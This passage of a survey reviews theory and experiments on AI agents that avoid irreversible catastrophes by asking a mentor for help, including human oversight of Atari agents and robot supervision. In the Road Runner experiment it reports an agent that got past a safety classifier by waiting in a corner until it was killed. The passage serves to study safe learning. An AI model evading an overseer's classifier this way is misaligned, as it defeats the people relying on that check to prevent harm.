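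Plaut and colleagues later obtained slightly different rates of T^(−1/(2n+2)) for regret and T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) for queries. In one dimension, a million steps require only about 32,000 queries, but the regret rises to 0.03. In ten dimensions, they require about 534,000 queries, and the regret is 0.53. Plaut and colleagues describe this exponential dependence on dimension as typical of online learning that relies on distances between inputs.

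### When errors near the cut-off are harmless

An adversary who can place inputs exactly can force endless errors about which side of an ice cut-off they fall on. Standard online learning counts every error equally, so the problem is hopeless in that setting. Local generalization makes the problem much easier because the adversary can force these errors only close to the cut-off, where both actions are almost equally safe.

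Plaut and colleagues use this fact in a second algorithm, for inputs that are single numbers. The agent divides the range of inputs into buckets, asks once in each bucket it visits, and copies the answer whenever it returns. Once it has used a bucket often enough, it splits the bucket in half and asks again in whichever half has no answer yet.

For example, an agent might run for a million steps, start with 10,000 buckets, and split a bucket after every 100 uses. Only the bucket that contains the cut-off can cause errors. If the adversary puts every input there and L is 1, the agent may make 100 errors with a loss of up to 0.0001 each, then 100 with a loss of up to 0.00005 each, and so on. The total loss is at most 0.01 + 0.005 + 0.0025 + …, or 0.02. The agent makes at most 50,000 queries. Unlike the figures in the table, these include all the constants.

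Avoiding catastrophe with a mentor is in one respect easier than ordinary online learning, where no algorithm can learn this class of policies against an unrestricted adversary. Whether the same is true of every class with a finite VC dimension is an open question.

### What the designer still has to supply

The agent has no prior over worlds, but its designer must supply a class of policies that includes the mentor's. This requires less than a list of possible worlds, since it concerns only what the mentor does, not what would happen if the mentor did something else. The payoffs may even change from step to step. Kosoy's robot could drive onto melting ice in March because the ice never changed in any of its hypotheses. Here, if the robot's inputs include the date and temperature, its inputs in March are unlike those on any day the mentor crossed, so it asks. If the inputs omit them, the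 mentor may act differently in two situations that look identical to the robot, which violates the assumption that the mentor follows a fixed policy.

Computing time is a serious obstacle because Hedge has to keep a weight for every policy on its list, although the agent doesn't have to calculate a posterior over worlds. In the one-dimensional example with smooth inputs, the upper bound on the number of policies is 410,000 if the VC dimension is 1 and about 10⁵⁶ if it is 10. No computer could store 10⁵⁶ weights. Plaut and colleagues list a faster algorithm among the open problems.

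The designer must also know the horizon. In the later paper, Plaut and colleagues remark that a standard trick removes this requirement by restarting the agent with a horizon twice as long each time it reaches the end of the current one. This works for ordinary sublinear regret, but it can't make the total risk go to zero, because any extra risk from the first short run stays in the total.

Finally, the regret formula, like that of standard online learning, compares the agent with the mentor only on the inputs that the agent meets. If the robot's own choices lead it onto a frozen lake that its mentor would have avoided, the formula compares it only with how well the mentor would have coped from there. The later paper instead compares the agent and the mentor when each follows its own path from the same starting state, and it requires the agent to earn reward as well as stay safe.

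## Earning reward in a world that never resets

The guarantee in the previous section concerns only the chance of catastrophe, so a delivery robot could satisfy it by never leaving its garage. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues also require the agent to earn reward. They prove that it can earn nearly as much as its mentor while asking for help on a shrinking share of steps. The proof applies to MDPs that never reset and may have infinitely many states and irreversible moves. They posted the work in 2025 and published the final version in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2026. They suggest that it may be the first formal proof that an agent can earn high reward and become self-sufficient under these conditions.

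The agent is almost the same as before. It still combines a learner that predicts the mentor's actions with a test that makes the agent ask the mentor for help in unfamiliar situations. Most of the new work is in the proof, which shows that an agent able to avoid catastrophe in a sufficiently general sense will earn reward without further changes.

### Two paths from the same start

The agent's situation, or state, is still a list of n numbers, but its action now affects which state comes next. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent may reach states from which it can never return. The agent does not use its rewards, so the theorem holds even if it never sees them.

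Regret is the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's, when both start in the same state and each follows its own path.

In the "Heaven or Hell" problem, suppose the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent goes to Hell. A comparison on the agent's own states shows no loss after the first step, but the new comparison gives a regret of T − 1, which is nearly all the available reward.

The number of errors is a poor guide to how much reward the agent has lost. An agent that makes only one error in a million steps may lose 999,990 steps of reward if that error comes on step 10 and leads into a trap that gives no reward. The agent's path can also differ from the mentor's by chance, since a mentor who runs twice from the same state may end up in different places. Regret therefore compares averages over all possible runs.

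### From constant feedback to occasional answers

The proof consists of three reductions, each showing that anyone who can solve an easier problem can also solve a harder one.

The easiest problem is ordinary online prediction, in which the learner finds out the right action after every step. The first reduction turns any learner for this problem into one that gets answers only when it asks. The new learner queries on each step with a fixed small probability p and ignores the other steps. As with Hedge, the random queries give a fair sample of its errors, so its expected number of errors over the run is 1/p times the expected number on the queried steps.

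This multiplication can produce a large error count for most standard learners, whose errors can exceed those of the best policy in their class by roughly the square root of the number of steps. Over a million steps with p at 0.01, such a learner trains on 10,000 steps and may make 100 errors on them, which implies 10,000 overall. Plaut and colleagues found such bounds too weak for the last reduction, so they assume that the class of policies includes the mentor's exactly (realizability). With full feedback, a suitable learner then makes at most d errors if the class has Littlestone dimension d, or of the order of d log T + 1/σ errors if the class has only a finite VC dimension d but the states are σ-smooth.

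The second reduction also covers settings where catastrophe is possible. It adds the familiarity test to any learner that the first reduction produces, whereas the earlier paper proved its result only for Hedge. As before, each error adds at most L × r to the loss, where r is the distance within which a state counts as familiar, so the total loss is at most L × r times the number of errors.

This total is a sum over steps, whereas the earlier section used the product of the chances of survival. Plaut and colleagues interpret the sum as the total irreversible damage. Using a sum also avoids taking the logarithm of 0 when an action is certain to cause catastrophe.

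The agent never sees a payoff, so its behavior doesn't depend on the payoffs. A single bound therefore covers every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalization, including definitions that change from step to step. The third reduction depends on this.

### Why avoiding every catastrophe brings reward

The last reduction leaves the agent unchanged. It first splits regret into two parts, using the reward the mentor would earn on a single step if it were put in the agent's current state.

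- State-based regret is what the mentor earns along its own path, minus what it would earn, one step at a time, in the states the agent visits.
- Action-based regret is what the mentor would earn in the agent's states, minus what the agent actually earns there.

State-based and action-based regret add up to the total regret, because the hypothetical quantity they share cancels. An agent in Hell has no action-based regret, because no agent could do better there, but its state-based regret is enormous. An agent that reaches the right states but acts poorly in them has high action-based regret and no state-based regret.

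Action-based regret is easy to limit. The agent loses nothing on steps where it does what the mentor would do and at most 1 on any other step, so this regret is no larger than the number of errors, which the first reduction already limits.

For state-based regret, the proof tracks the gap between where the mentor and the agent are likely to be on step t. This gap is the largest difference, over all sets of states, between the mentor's probability of being in the set and the agent's. It starts at 0. If the agent always did what the mentor would do, the gap could not grow, because applying the same rule to two probability distributions never moves them further apart. It grows only when the agent departs from the mentor's policy, and then by no more than the difference this makes to the probabilities of the agent's next state.

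The guarantee about catastrophe limits this growth. For any choice of a set of states at each step, catastrophe can be defined as landing outside that step's set, so an action's payoff is its chance of landing inside. The agent's total loss on these payoffs is at most some small number R for every choice of sets, including the one that shows the drift at its largest, so the drift never exceeds R. Since no step pays more than 1, the mentor's expected reward on each step is at most R higher on its own path than in the agent's states. Over T steps, state-based regret is at most T × R.

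The robot in the garage shows why avoiding catastrophe in one problem is not enough. The robot is safe if catastrophe means falling into the river. But if catastrophe means failing to leave the garage, the robot causes one on its first step, while a mentor who drives out never does. An algorithm that never sees the payoffs can't adjust to the definition in use, so if its guarantee covers both, it must leave the garage when the mentor would and also stay off thin ice.

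In the second reduction, the average loss of reward vanishes because the total risk R goes to zero as the horizon T grows. If R stayed constant, T × R would grow as fast as T and the result would be useless. The reduction therefore needs R to go to zero, even though this may have seemed excessive when the only aim was to avoid catastrophe.

### The theorem at work on one river

The main theorem has four assumptions:

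- The agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's.
- Either this class has Littlestone dimension d, or it has VC dimension d and the states are σ-smooth.
- Copying the mentor's action from a nearby state changes the chance of landing in any set of states by at most L times the distance.
- The agent knows the horizon T.

Plaut and colleagues set r to T^(−1/(n+1)) and p to T^(−1/(2n+2)). They then prove that, apart from constants,

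- regret is at most L × T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) × (d log T + 1/σ), and
- the expected number of queries is at most T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) × (d + 1/σ + Dⁿ).

Here Dⁿ is the expected nth power of the greatest distance between any two states the agent visits. The 1/σ terms disappear in the Littlestone case. The theorem covers two actions. When there are more, the agent runs one copy of the learner per action, as before.

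Suppose a robot makes one delivery a day across a river whose ice is between 0 and 1 metre thick. Crossing on the ice earns 1 and using the bridge earns 0.5. If the ice breaks, the robot sinks and earns 0 forever. Otherwise, it starts the next day at the depot with a new ice thickness, whichever route it took. The mentor crosses on the ice when it is at least as thick as some cut-off, which the robot knows is one of 1,024 values, so d is 10. Ice above the cut-off never breaks. Below it, the risk of breaking rises by one percentage point per centimetre, so L is 1 per metre.

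For a horizon of 100 million days, the formulas give p = 0.01 and r = 0.0001, or a tenth of a millimetre of ice. The learner makes at most 10 errors on the days with a random query, so its expected total over the whole run is at most 1,000. Each error raises the robot's chance of falling in by at most 0.0001, so the drift is at most 0.1.

The action-based regret is at most 1,000, and the state-based regret is at most 0.1 × 100 million, or 10 million. Almost all of the possible loss comes from the chance that the robot is lying on the riverbed while the mentor is still making deliveries, rather than from the errors themselves. To keep regret within these bounds, the robot asks about a million times at random and roughly 10,000 more times because the ice is unfamiliar, or on about one day in a hundred.

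A designer could do better here by making r ten times smaller. This would add fewer than 100,000 queries and cut the limit on regret to about a million. Plaut and colleagues chose settings that keep the formulas simple but make the bounds somewhat looser.

With the theorem's settings, a run of only 10,000 days has r = 0.01 and p = 0.1. The robot may then make 100 errors that each add a risk of 0.01, so the drift may be as large as 1. The bound then guarantees nothing, though the robot might still do well.

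### Asking for trial runs instead

In *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard, Mann and colleagues, 2019), the learner asks for a different kind of help. It requests a roll-out, which is a trial run of a policy it specifies. In the Heaven or Hell problem, it could request one trial of each action and then take the better one. The helper can provide this without knowing the right action, as long as they know what happens when the requested policy is run.

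For a large class of MDPs with irreversible moves, Maillard and colleagues' algorithm has what they call an active regret of order √T and requests roll-outs with a total length of order log T. Over a million steps, ignoring constants, these figures are 1,000 and 14. For Plaut and colleagues' algorithm, both figures are about 32,000, even when each state is a single number. Maillard and colleagues also report that their algorithm beat two standard ones, R-Max and UCRL, in some small grid worlds.

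The comparison is less one-sided than it looks from these figures. The bound for roll-outs contains a quantity γ*, which roughly measures how bad an irreversible action can be. In their earlier paper, Plaut and colleagues object that γ* makes both the regret and the number of roll-outs linear in the worst case. Like Kosoy's method, the roll-out method also needs a finite number of states, and its regret bound grows in proportion to that number.

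The difference in the kind of help may matter more in practice. A trial run from the current state is useful only if it leaves the learner where it was. A good simulator allows this, but where one exists, trial and error is mostly harmless anyway, as the opening section explained. During an operation, there is no spare copy of the patient to test the next cut on, but a surgeon can still say what they would do.

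### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem only compares the robot's reward with the mentor's. If the mentor on the river distrusts ice and always takes the bridge, a robot that earns 0.5 a day forever satisfies the theorem. The robot can't notice that it could earn twice as much, because it ignores rewards. Kosoy's agent can outperform a mediocre mentor, but only if the mentor is sane in her sense. Plaut and colleagues don't assume this, so their guarantee is weaker.

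The robot must also know a class of policies that includes the mentor's. Suppose the mentor also looks at the colour of the ice, which the robot can see but which no policy in its class uses. The familiarity test still limits the damage from each error, provided that colour counts towards the distance between states. But nothing now limits the number of errors, and with a risk of 0.0001 on each of 100 million days, the robot would almost certainly end up in the river. If the robot can't see the colour, the theorem doesn't apply either, because it assumes that the state contains everything relevant.

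The third assumption is stricter than it looks. In the previous section, copying the mentor's action from a nearby situation only had to be nearly as safe as the mentor's own choice. Now it must also lead to nearly the same places, because the proof limits every difference between the two paths, whether or not it affects reward. The river example meets this condition only because the robot is back at the depot the next morning whichever way it went. Suppose each step lasts a minute and the state includes the robot's position. If the mentor drives onto the ice at 20 cm but turns towards the bridge at 19.9 cm, the robot will be in a different place a minute later. A millimetre's difference in ice thickness can therefore change the chance of landing in a given set from 0 to 1. L would have to be at least 1,000 per metre, and if the mentor can switch between arbitrarily close thicknesses, no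 L is large enough.

Plaut and colleagues would answer, as they did about traffic lights, that a better encoding places such situations far apart. But an encoding that separates 19.9 cm from 20 cm already more or less contains the mentor's cut-off. They list as future work a less strict version of local generalization and a more realistic account of how an agent could recognise unfamiliar states, since their agent has to measure distances perfectly.

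The number of steps the agent needs still grows steeply with the number of dimensions. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the share of reward that it may lose over T steps is T^(−1/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions. Getting this down to 1 per cent takes 100 million steps if each state is one number, a trillion if it is two, and 10⁴⁴ if it is ten. Ronald Ortner and Daniil Ryabko obtained the same exponent in 2012 for infinite MDPs in which every error is recoverable, so irreversible moves may not be the cause. In both cases, the learner has to gather experience from all over a large space. Plaut and colleagues think that a set of examples collected beforehand could improve their bounds considerably, because the agent would no longer need to cover the whole space with queries.

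Finally, each horizon still needs its own agent. Restarting with a doubled horizon can't preserve the reward guarantee either, because a robot that falls in during one of the short early runs earns nothing in any later run, so its expected loss grows in proportion to the total number of steps.

### Doing without the mentor

A mentor may not always be available, and Plaut and colleagues named cautious learning without one as a subject for future work. They give the example of someone who becomes more careful about food after a bad but nonfatal case of food poisoning, which is a kind of learning their own agent can't do.

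Liaw and Plaut (2026) study a simplified version of the problem in *Learning When Not to Learn*. They point out that as AI systems multiply, giving each one a human supervisor may be impractical, and that even a system with help on the way may have to behave safely until the help arrives. Their agent already has a policy that works in familiar situations. On each step it either commits, which means following this policy, or abstains, which always earns 0. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The agent sees the reward for committing only when it commits.

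Familiarity is again measured by distance, this time from one fixed point where committing is known to be worthwhile. The reward for committing changes by at most L per unit of distance. At distance 5, a trial can therefore lose at most 5L, and what the agent learns may be worth that loss. At distance 1,000,000, the possible loss is probably too large to risk.

Liaw and Plaut prove that an agent must account for this distance. If very distant inputs are common enough to make the average distance infinite, then for some reward functions, an agent that commits on its first step regardless of the input has infinite expected regret. Many standard bandit algorithms do this, because they begin by trying every action once.

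They also prove that caution can't help if every input is far away. Suppose L is 1, the horizon is 1,000 steps, and every input is at distance 1,000. In one world, committing always earns 1, so an agent that never commits loses 1,000. In another, committing earns −999, so the first attempt loses 999. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart until it commits, so its average loss over the two is at least 499.5. This is the two-world problem from the opening section, with a large loss in place of a trap.

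Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut give an algorithm with sublinear expected regret when inputs are drawn independently from any fixed distribution. It commits only within a trusted region around the familiar point, and only where its observations so far don't show that committing does harm. The region is larger for longer horizons. The regret bound worsens exponentially with the number of dimensions, as it does when the agent has a mentor.

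The model has no states to move between, so committing to an action can do great harm but can't affect which situations the agent faces next. The model also requires an action that is safe in every situation. A surgical robot can safely decline to begin an operation, but after the first incision, doing nothing may be fatal too.

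## Tests with trained neural networks

Plaut and colleagues' agent has to measure perfectly how far its present situation is from earlier ones, and several of the other designs can't run on any computer. Engineers usually build learning agents from neural networks, programs with many adjustable numbers that training tunes so that their outputs earn more reward. None of the theorems covers such an agent. Researchers have instead tested trained networks in games, simulators and a few real machines, with a helper available, and counted the failures. To ask for help in time, a network has to detect that a situation is unfamiliar in a way that matters, and the experiments give some reason to doubt that it can.

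### A person who blocks fatal moves

An agent doesn't have to decide when to ask if a person watches every step. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tried this with agents learning three Atari video games, with two of the researchers acting as overseers. The overseer saw each move before it took effect. If the move would have caused a catastrophe, the overseer substituted a safe one and the agent received a penalty. After about four and a half hours, a classifier trained on the overseer's decisions took over blocking moves for the rest of the run.

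Nothing that happens in an Atari game does real harm, so the researchers chose certain outcomes to treat as catastrophic. In Pong, the agent must not move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it must not shoot its own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner, it must not lose a life on the first level. An overseer can prevent any of these at the last moment without being good at the game. Losing a point in Pong would have been much harder to prevent, because the decisive error often comes hundreds of frames earlier.

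In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents learned to play well without causing any catastrophes, while agents without oversight caused more than ten thousand in each game. The Pong classifier also stopped an agent that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

Oversight worked less well in Road Runner. A coyote chases the agent's character, and the agent can replay part of the first level and score more points by dying at the right moment. The classifier blocked the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen until the coyote killed it, which the classifier did not label as dangerous. Deaths rose almost to the rate without oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the classifier's training data and trained it again. This reduced deaths to about one in 10,000 frames,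 compared with one in 200 for an agent without oversight. The agent could get past the classifier without any plan to deceive it, because it tried a huge number of moves and the reward reinforced those that weren't blocked.

Saunders and colleagues also tested penalties without blocking. In Pong, the penalty was far larger than anything the agent could win, yet the agent kept occasionally entering the forbidden zone. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of making a forbidden move varied between one in a billion and 0.3. The attempts stopped only when the researchers switched off learning and made the agent always take its most probable action. They concluded that the network was forgetting, and had to cause a catastrophe from time to time to relearn how bad it was. The agents in the theorems can ask less and less partly because they keep what they learn from each query,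 so a network that forgets may need permanent oversight.

### The human time it would take

The overseer's total time is the number of seconds spent on each frame, multiplied by the number of catastrophic examples the classifier needs and the number of frames watched per example. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 120 examples and 166 frames, for a total of a little over four hours. A fairly safe agent takes far more of the overseer's time because it produces catastrophic examples less often. An agent that has already learned to avoid the forbidden zone attempts to enter it only about once in 100,000 frames, so collecting 120 examples from it would take 110 days of uninterrupted watching.

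Saunders and colleagues estimated that human oversight would take at least a year for Montezuma's Revenge, a game with ledges in many different rooms. An agent might need 100 million frames to reach all those rooms, and the overseer would have to wait until it did.

They suggested calling the person only when the agent approaches something dangerous or new. They pointed out that this rule must have no false negatives, because any new kind of catastrophe it misses will happen with nobody watching.

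### Before or after the mistake

Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, studied agents that call for help once they are stuck. In one simulation, a robot arm can knock a peg off the table, where the arm can't reach it but a person could pick it up. A classifier estimates the probability that the agent's current state is reversible, and the agent requests a reset when that probability is below one half.

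At each reset, the supervisor also labels earlier states as reversible or irreversible. Every state after the first irreversible one is irreversible too, so the supervisor only has to find the first one. Repeatedly halving the run finds it in about 15 answers for a run of 25,000 steps. The agents needed 80 resets and roughly 1,000 labels to learn to move a mug, and 124 resets and roughly 2,100 labels to learn to insert a peg. That is about one reset for every 25,000 steps. A simulated running animal that could flip onto its back needed around 750 resets.

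The classifier learns from examples of irreversible states, so the agent has to get stuck to learn. After deciding to ask, it may move at random for a while to collect more examples. This is reasonable only because the supervisor can put the peg back.

An agent needs warning of a mistake early enough to ask for help. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019) tested whether an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks, could provide that warning. In CoinRun, a platform game with many levels, methods such as averaging the networks or adding a classifier to block dangerous actions did not significantly reduce catastrophes on unseen levels, although they had worked in a simpler grid world. But the ensemble's uncertainty helped predict whether a catastrophe would happen within a few steps, so it could help the agent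 decide whether to call a person.

### A coin in the wrong place

A later experiment in the same game was less encouraging. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained an agent on levels where the coin it had to collect was always at the far right, then tested it on levels where the coin could be anywhere. The agent had learned to go right, so it jumped over the coin and kept going to the wall. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, where an agent competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

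The mentor was a second network trained on the test levels. It supplied one action each time the agent asked. The researchers compared several rules for asking, testing each on 1,000 levels.

Five of the rules relied on the agent's confidence. The agent's network gives each action a probability, and under one rule the agent asks for help when the highest probability falls below a threshold. The designer sets this threshold using the probabilities recorded in training. If the highest probability was below some value on 20 per cent of training steps, an agent using that value as its threshold asks on about 20 per cent of test steps.

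All five rules improved on never asking, but the agent mostly asked at the far wall, after it had missed the coin, and rarely when it came across the coin. An action's probability shows how strongly the network favors it. Going right had always been rewarded in training, so the network remained confident in that action even when the coin was in the middle of the level. Clouse's learner could fail in a similar way, by confidently favoring an action it had never tried.

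The researchers then tried Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector that works as a learned version of the distance test for unfamiliar inputs. It maps familiar observations to points near a common centre and counts an observation as unfamiliar if its point lies far from that centre. With the raw screen image as input, it did only slightly better than the confidence rules, possibly because the coin takes up so few pixels compared with the background and the monsters. It did better with the agent's internal features, the numbers in the network's second-to-last layer, but the researchers still found no connection between the agent's requests and the appearance of the coin.

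Asking at random, with the same probability on every step, clearly beat the confidence rules and did about as well as the anomaly detectors. The researchers suspect this is because random requests come throughout the level, so the mentor can steer the agent early on. Random asking would protect poorly against a sudden danger. An agent with a 10 per cent chance of asking on each step has an 88 per cent chance of asking at least once in any 20 steps, but if a single step is fatal, it has a 90 per cent chance of taking that step without asking.

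To find out how good a rule could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two further networks on the test levels, with the mentor present, to choose between the agent's action and the mentor's at each step. Both did far better than the other rules, and even better than the mentor playing alone. The network that received the screen image asked on 11.4 per cent of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The network that received only the agent's internal features asked on 6.1 per cent of steps with the coin present and 13.4 per cent with it absent, mostly near ledges, where the mentor could guide the agent to a good landing.

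The researchers infer that the agent's internal features don't represent the coin. The coin's position never varied during training, so a network could earn full reward while ignoring it. If they are right, no measure calculated from those features can reveal that the coin has moved. The evidence is indirect, since it comes from how another network used the features rather than from an attempt to read the coin's position from them. The ledge strategy shows that an agent can ask for help at useful moments without representing the coin. But the network learned that strategy by practising on the test levels with the mentor, which an agent can't safely do when a mistake could be fatal.

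Kenton and colleagues may have had more success because they were predicting catastrophes. A network that loses reward whenever it encounters a danger in training is likely to learn to represent that danger.

### Nineteen environments

Several of the same researchers then tested whether the CoinRun result was a special case. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, built a benchmark from 19 environments, including grid mazes, video games and simulated robot-arm tasks. In each environment, a network first learns to do a set of training tasks well by itself. It is then tested on different tasks, with a mentor it has never worked with. The mentors are again programs, either networks trained on the test tasks or hand-written rules.

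Each query subtracts a fraction α of the mentor's average reward per step from the agent's score. If the mentor earns 10 points in 100 steps and α is 0.5, each query subtracts 0.05 points, and an agent that asks on every step scores about 5 points. The researchers scored each method over a range of values of α because some users have more help available than others.

The comparison covered 23 methods and more than 2,600 trained policies. No method came first in more than three of the 19 environments, and asking at random again beat more sophisticated rules in several. Confidence rules significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 environments, although Deep SVDD had done better in the CoinRun study. A designer therefore can't choose a rule based on its results in other environments.

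As in CoinRun, the researchers also trained some rules directly on the test tasks to see what was possible. In 15 environments, these rules did better when given the raw observation than when given only the agent's internal features or action probabilities. This suggests that a network trained only to do a task learns little usable information about when it will fail. In 10 environments, the rules trained on the test tasks substantially outperformed the best ordinary method. Better rules for asking therefore exist, but comparing a single number with a threshold doesn't produce them.

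The agents in these two studies never learned from the mentor's answers, so they could not become self-sufficient, as the agents in the theorems do. The benchmark also resets after every episode, so no disaster in it is permanent.

### Learning from the mentor's corrections

Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, trained an agent that learns from each answer and also learns when to ask. Their main test is a driving simulator with heavy traffic. The mentor is another network, which completes 84 per cent of its own test drives.

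The mentor watches the first two drives and corrects the agent's mistakes. The agent uses these corrections to train a scoring network to give +1 to an action that differs clearly from the mentor's and −1 to the mentor's own action. Training also passes scores back to the steps leading up to a disagreement, so the agent can ask for help before it makes a mistake. The agent asks when its intended action scores higher than about 95 per cent of the actions it would take in situations it has already met by itself. The mentor then drives until the two nearly agree again.

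After at most 2,000 steps of the mentor's help, the agent completed 82 per cent of its test drives. With the same amount of help, two methods in which the agent asks when it is uncertain reached 60 and 58 per cent. Without the step that passes scores back, the original agent completed 57 per cent.

An uncertainty measure based on how much the agent's proposed actions vary can mislead. In one example, it gave no warning of a safety violation when the car in front suddenly turned right. In another, it triggered a needless request on a curve the agent could already handle. Networks trained on the same examples can all propose the same wrong action, so their agreement doesn't prove the action is safe.

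The success rates come from drives that the agent made alone after training. They show that it learned more from its 2,000 steps of help, but they don't show that it would ask for help before a new kind of accident. The scoring network learns about danger from places where the mentor has intervened, so it may not give a high score to a danger unlike any it encountered there. Cai and colleagues also assumed that the mentor always acts correctly, and they ran no tests with human drivers.

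### People supervising real robots

In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a real robot arm on five tasks, including plugging in a USB connector and folding a towel. Under an earlier method, in which an operator watches the training and corrects the arm, the human intervention rate averaged 54 per cent. Lin and colleagues reduced it to 0.77 per cent, while average success rose from about 84 to 90 per cent.

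Most of the help now comes from two automatic controllers. One steers the arm back towards a recorded demonstration, and the other combines ready-made movements using the estimated positions of the objects. A scheduler learns when to use each controller and when to let the policy being trained control the arm. It also sometimes makes the policy work unaided, because constant help would hide how competent the policy had become.

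However, the scheduler cannot call a human. A person can take over as a safety override, but they have to notice the danger themselves, so they must keep watching even though the intervention rate was low.

Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, used data from 134 simulated missions to train a rule for when a robot should ask for help. They tested it with 20 people, most of them novices, who each supervised a four-legged robot as it explored an outdoor area in 10-minute sessions, while also checking the robot's identification of objects. They compared the learned rule with a fixed rule that sent an alert when the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds or had covered no new ground for 10 seconds.

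| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Area explored (square metres) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts that led to useful help | none | 47% | 63% |
| Reported workload (out of 100) | 52 | 44 | 39 |

Jiang and colleagues trained the rule to recognise when help would be useful, rather than when the robot was in danger. The rule earned reward for newly explored ground and for alerts that led to more of it, and it lost a point if nobody answered an alert and the robot made progress anyway. There was no penalty for damage. This reward suits a robot stuck in a narrow passage, but a robot near a drop should ask even if it would probably have been fine. With the learned rule, the robot took an average of 11 seconds after an alert to start exploring effectively again. A stuck robot can wait that long, but one walking towards an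 edge would have to stop first.

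## What the designs demand of the mentor and where they differ

Four designs have proofs about asking for help, unlike the neural networks in the previous section, none of which was guaranteed to ask in time. The four designs require quite different things from the mentor. The last column of the table describes the agent of Plaut and colleagues, which asks when a situation is unfamiliar.

| | Mentee | Delegative agent | Pessimistic agent | Familiarity-testing agent |
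|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the mentor must do | Act safely | Never enter a trap, and take the best action with probability above ε | Act safely | Follow a fixed policy that still works in similar situations |
| Worlds allowed | Every computable environment | MDPs with finitely many states | Every environment that a program can run within set limits | MDPs, even with infinitely many states |
| Needed beforehand | Priors over worlds and mentor policies | A finite list of worlds paired with mentors, the reward of each state, the horizon | Priors over worlds and mentor policies, a level of pessimism | A class of policies that includes the mentor's, a measure of distance, the horizon |
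| Reward | At least the mentor's, in the limit | Near the best possible, for long horizons | At least the mentor's, in the limit | Near the mentor's, for long horizons |
| Safety when acting alone | No guarantee | Probably enters no trap | Probably never the first to cause an event | Total added risk shrinks as the horizon grows |
| Queries | Probability goes to 0, at no known rate | Order of the fourth root of the horizon | Probability goes to 0, at no known rate | Sublinear, but close to linear if situations have many dimensions |
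| Computable | No | Yes, for a short list | Only for very simple lists | Yes, for a small class of policies |

Kosoy's delegative agent needs the best-behaved mentor, but it is also the only agent proven to approach the best possible reward. The other three reward guarantees are relative to the mentor's performance.

Kosoy's agent may also need less of the mentor's time. With ten hypotheses, five actions and ε = 0.1, her bound allows on the order of 80,000 delegations over a billion steps, leaving out a constant that she doesn't calculate. For Plaut and colleagues' agent, the figure is about 5.6 million, even when each state is a single number. But ten hypotheses is very few, and with a hundred, Kosoy's figure rises to about 4 million. There are no such figures for Mentee or the pessimistic agent. In the forum post *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen says only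 that a more pessimistic agent would need more observations before it started acting.

Every design needs the truth, or at least the mentor's true policy, to be among the possibilities the agent considers. In a forum discussion, a critic of delegative learning suggested that finding the right hypotheses is the main difficulty, and suspected that far more hypotheses lead to capable behaviour than to behaviour that is both capable and safe. Kosoy replied that any system clever enough to cause or prevent a global disaster must already have sophisticated models of people, so requiring it to model its mentor adds little. That is plausible for a very capable system, but a surgical robot could kill a patient without any useful model of its surgeon.

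### Safety without a definition of harm

None of the four agents contains a description of harm. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* explains that designers could program an agent to avoid every bad outcome if they could define them all, but in a complex world they can't. The agents instead treat the mentor's conduct as evidence of what is safe, and they differ in how they use that evidence.

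Suppose a hospital robot's mentor often gives a certain drug to adults but never to children. Mentee is bound by the mentor's habits only when it asks, so when it acts alone it will give the drug to a child if it expects a higher reward from doing so. Kosoy's agent will do this only if the mentor might do it under every hypothesis the agent still considers plausible. A sufficiently pessimistic agent refrains or defers, because it sees giving the drug to a child as unprecedented and thinks it might end all reward. Plaut and colleagues' agent looks for a similar patient to whom the mentor gave the drug. It may find one for a heavy seventeen-year-old, but probably not for a toddler.

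If the drug is in fact the best treatment for children, the last three agents will generally withhold it until the mentor goes first.

Paul Christiano's *Learning with Catastrophes* instead assumes that a human can act as an oracle, examining any record of observations and actions and deciding whether the agent made a catastrophically bad decision. The observations must also be plausible, so that the agent is responsible only for situations it could reasonably be expected to handle. Because the oracle can judge invented records, training can begin before the agent acts in the real world. Once the agent is at work, nobody has time to review its actions, and a single catastrophic record counts as failure.

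Christiano's agent therefore needs someone who can recognise a catastrophe, while the four mentored agents need someone who can avoid one.

### Letting the mentor act or letting the mentor veto

A person can avoid a danger without being able to recognise it. Suppose a control panel has ten buttons and, unknown to anyone, a particular sequence of twelve presses releases a toxic gas. An operator pressing buttons at random would have a one in a trillion chance of producing the sequence on any given attempt, so operators can work at the panel for decades without an accident. But if an agent proposes those twelve presses one at a time and an operator may veto each, the operator approves them all because each looks ordinary.

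For this reason Cohen and Hutter, like the designers of Mentee, see a risk in relying on a mentor who intervenes.

However, habit protects an operator only if they choose the whole sequence. If an agent presses the first eleven buttons and then asks, an operator who presses at random completes the sequence with probability one in ten. Kosoy's theorem doesn't cover such an operator, because it requires a mentor who is sane in her sense, meaning one who never takes the fatal action in any state, including after eleven presses.

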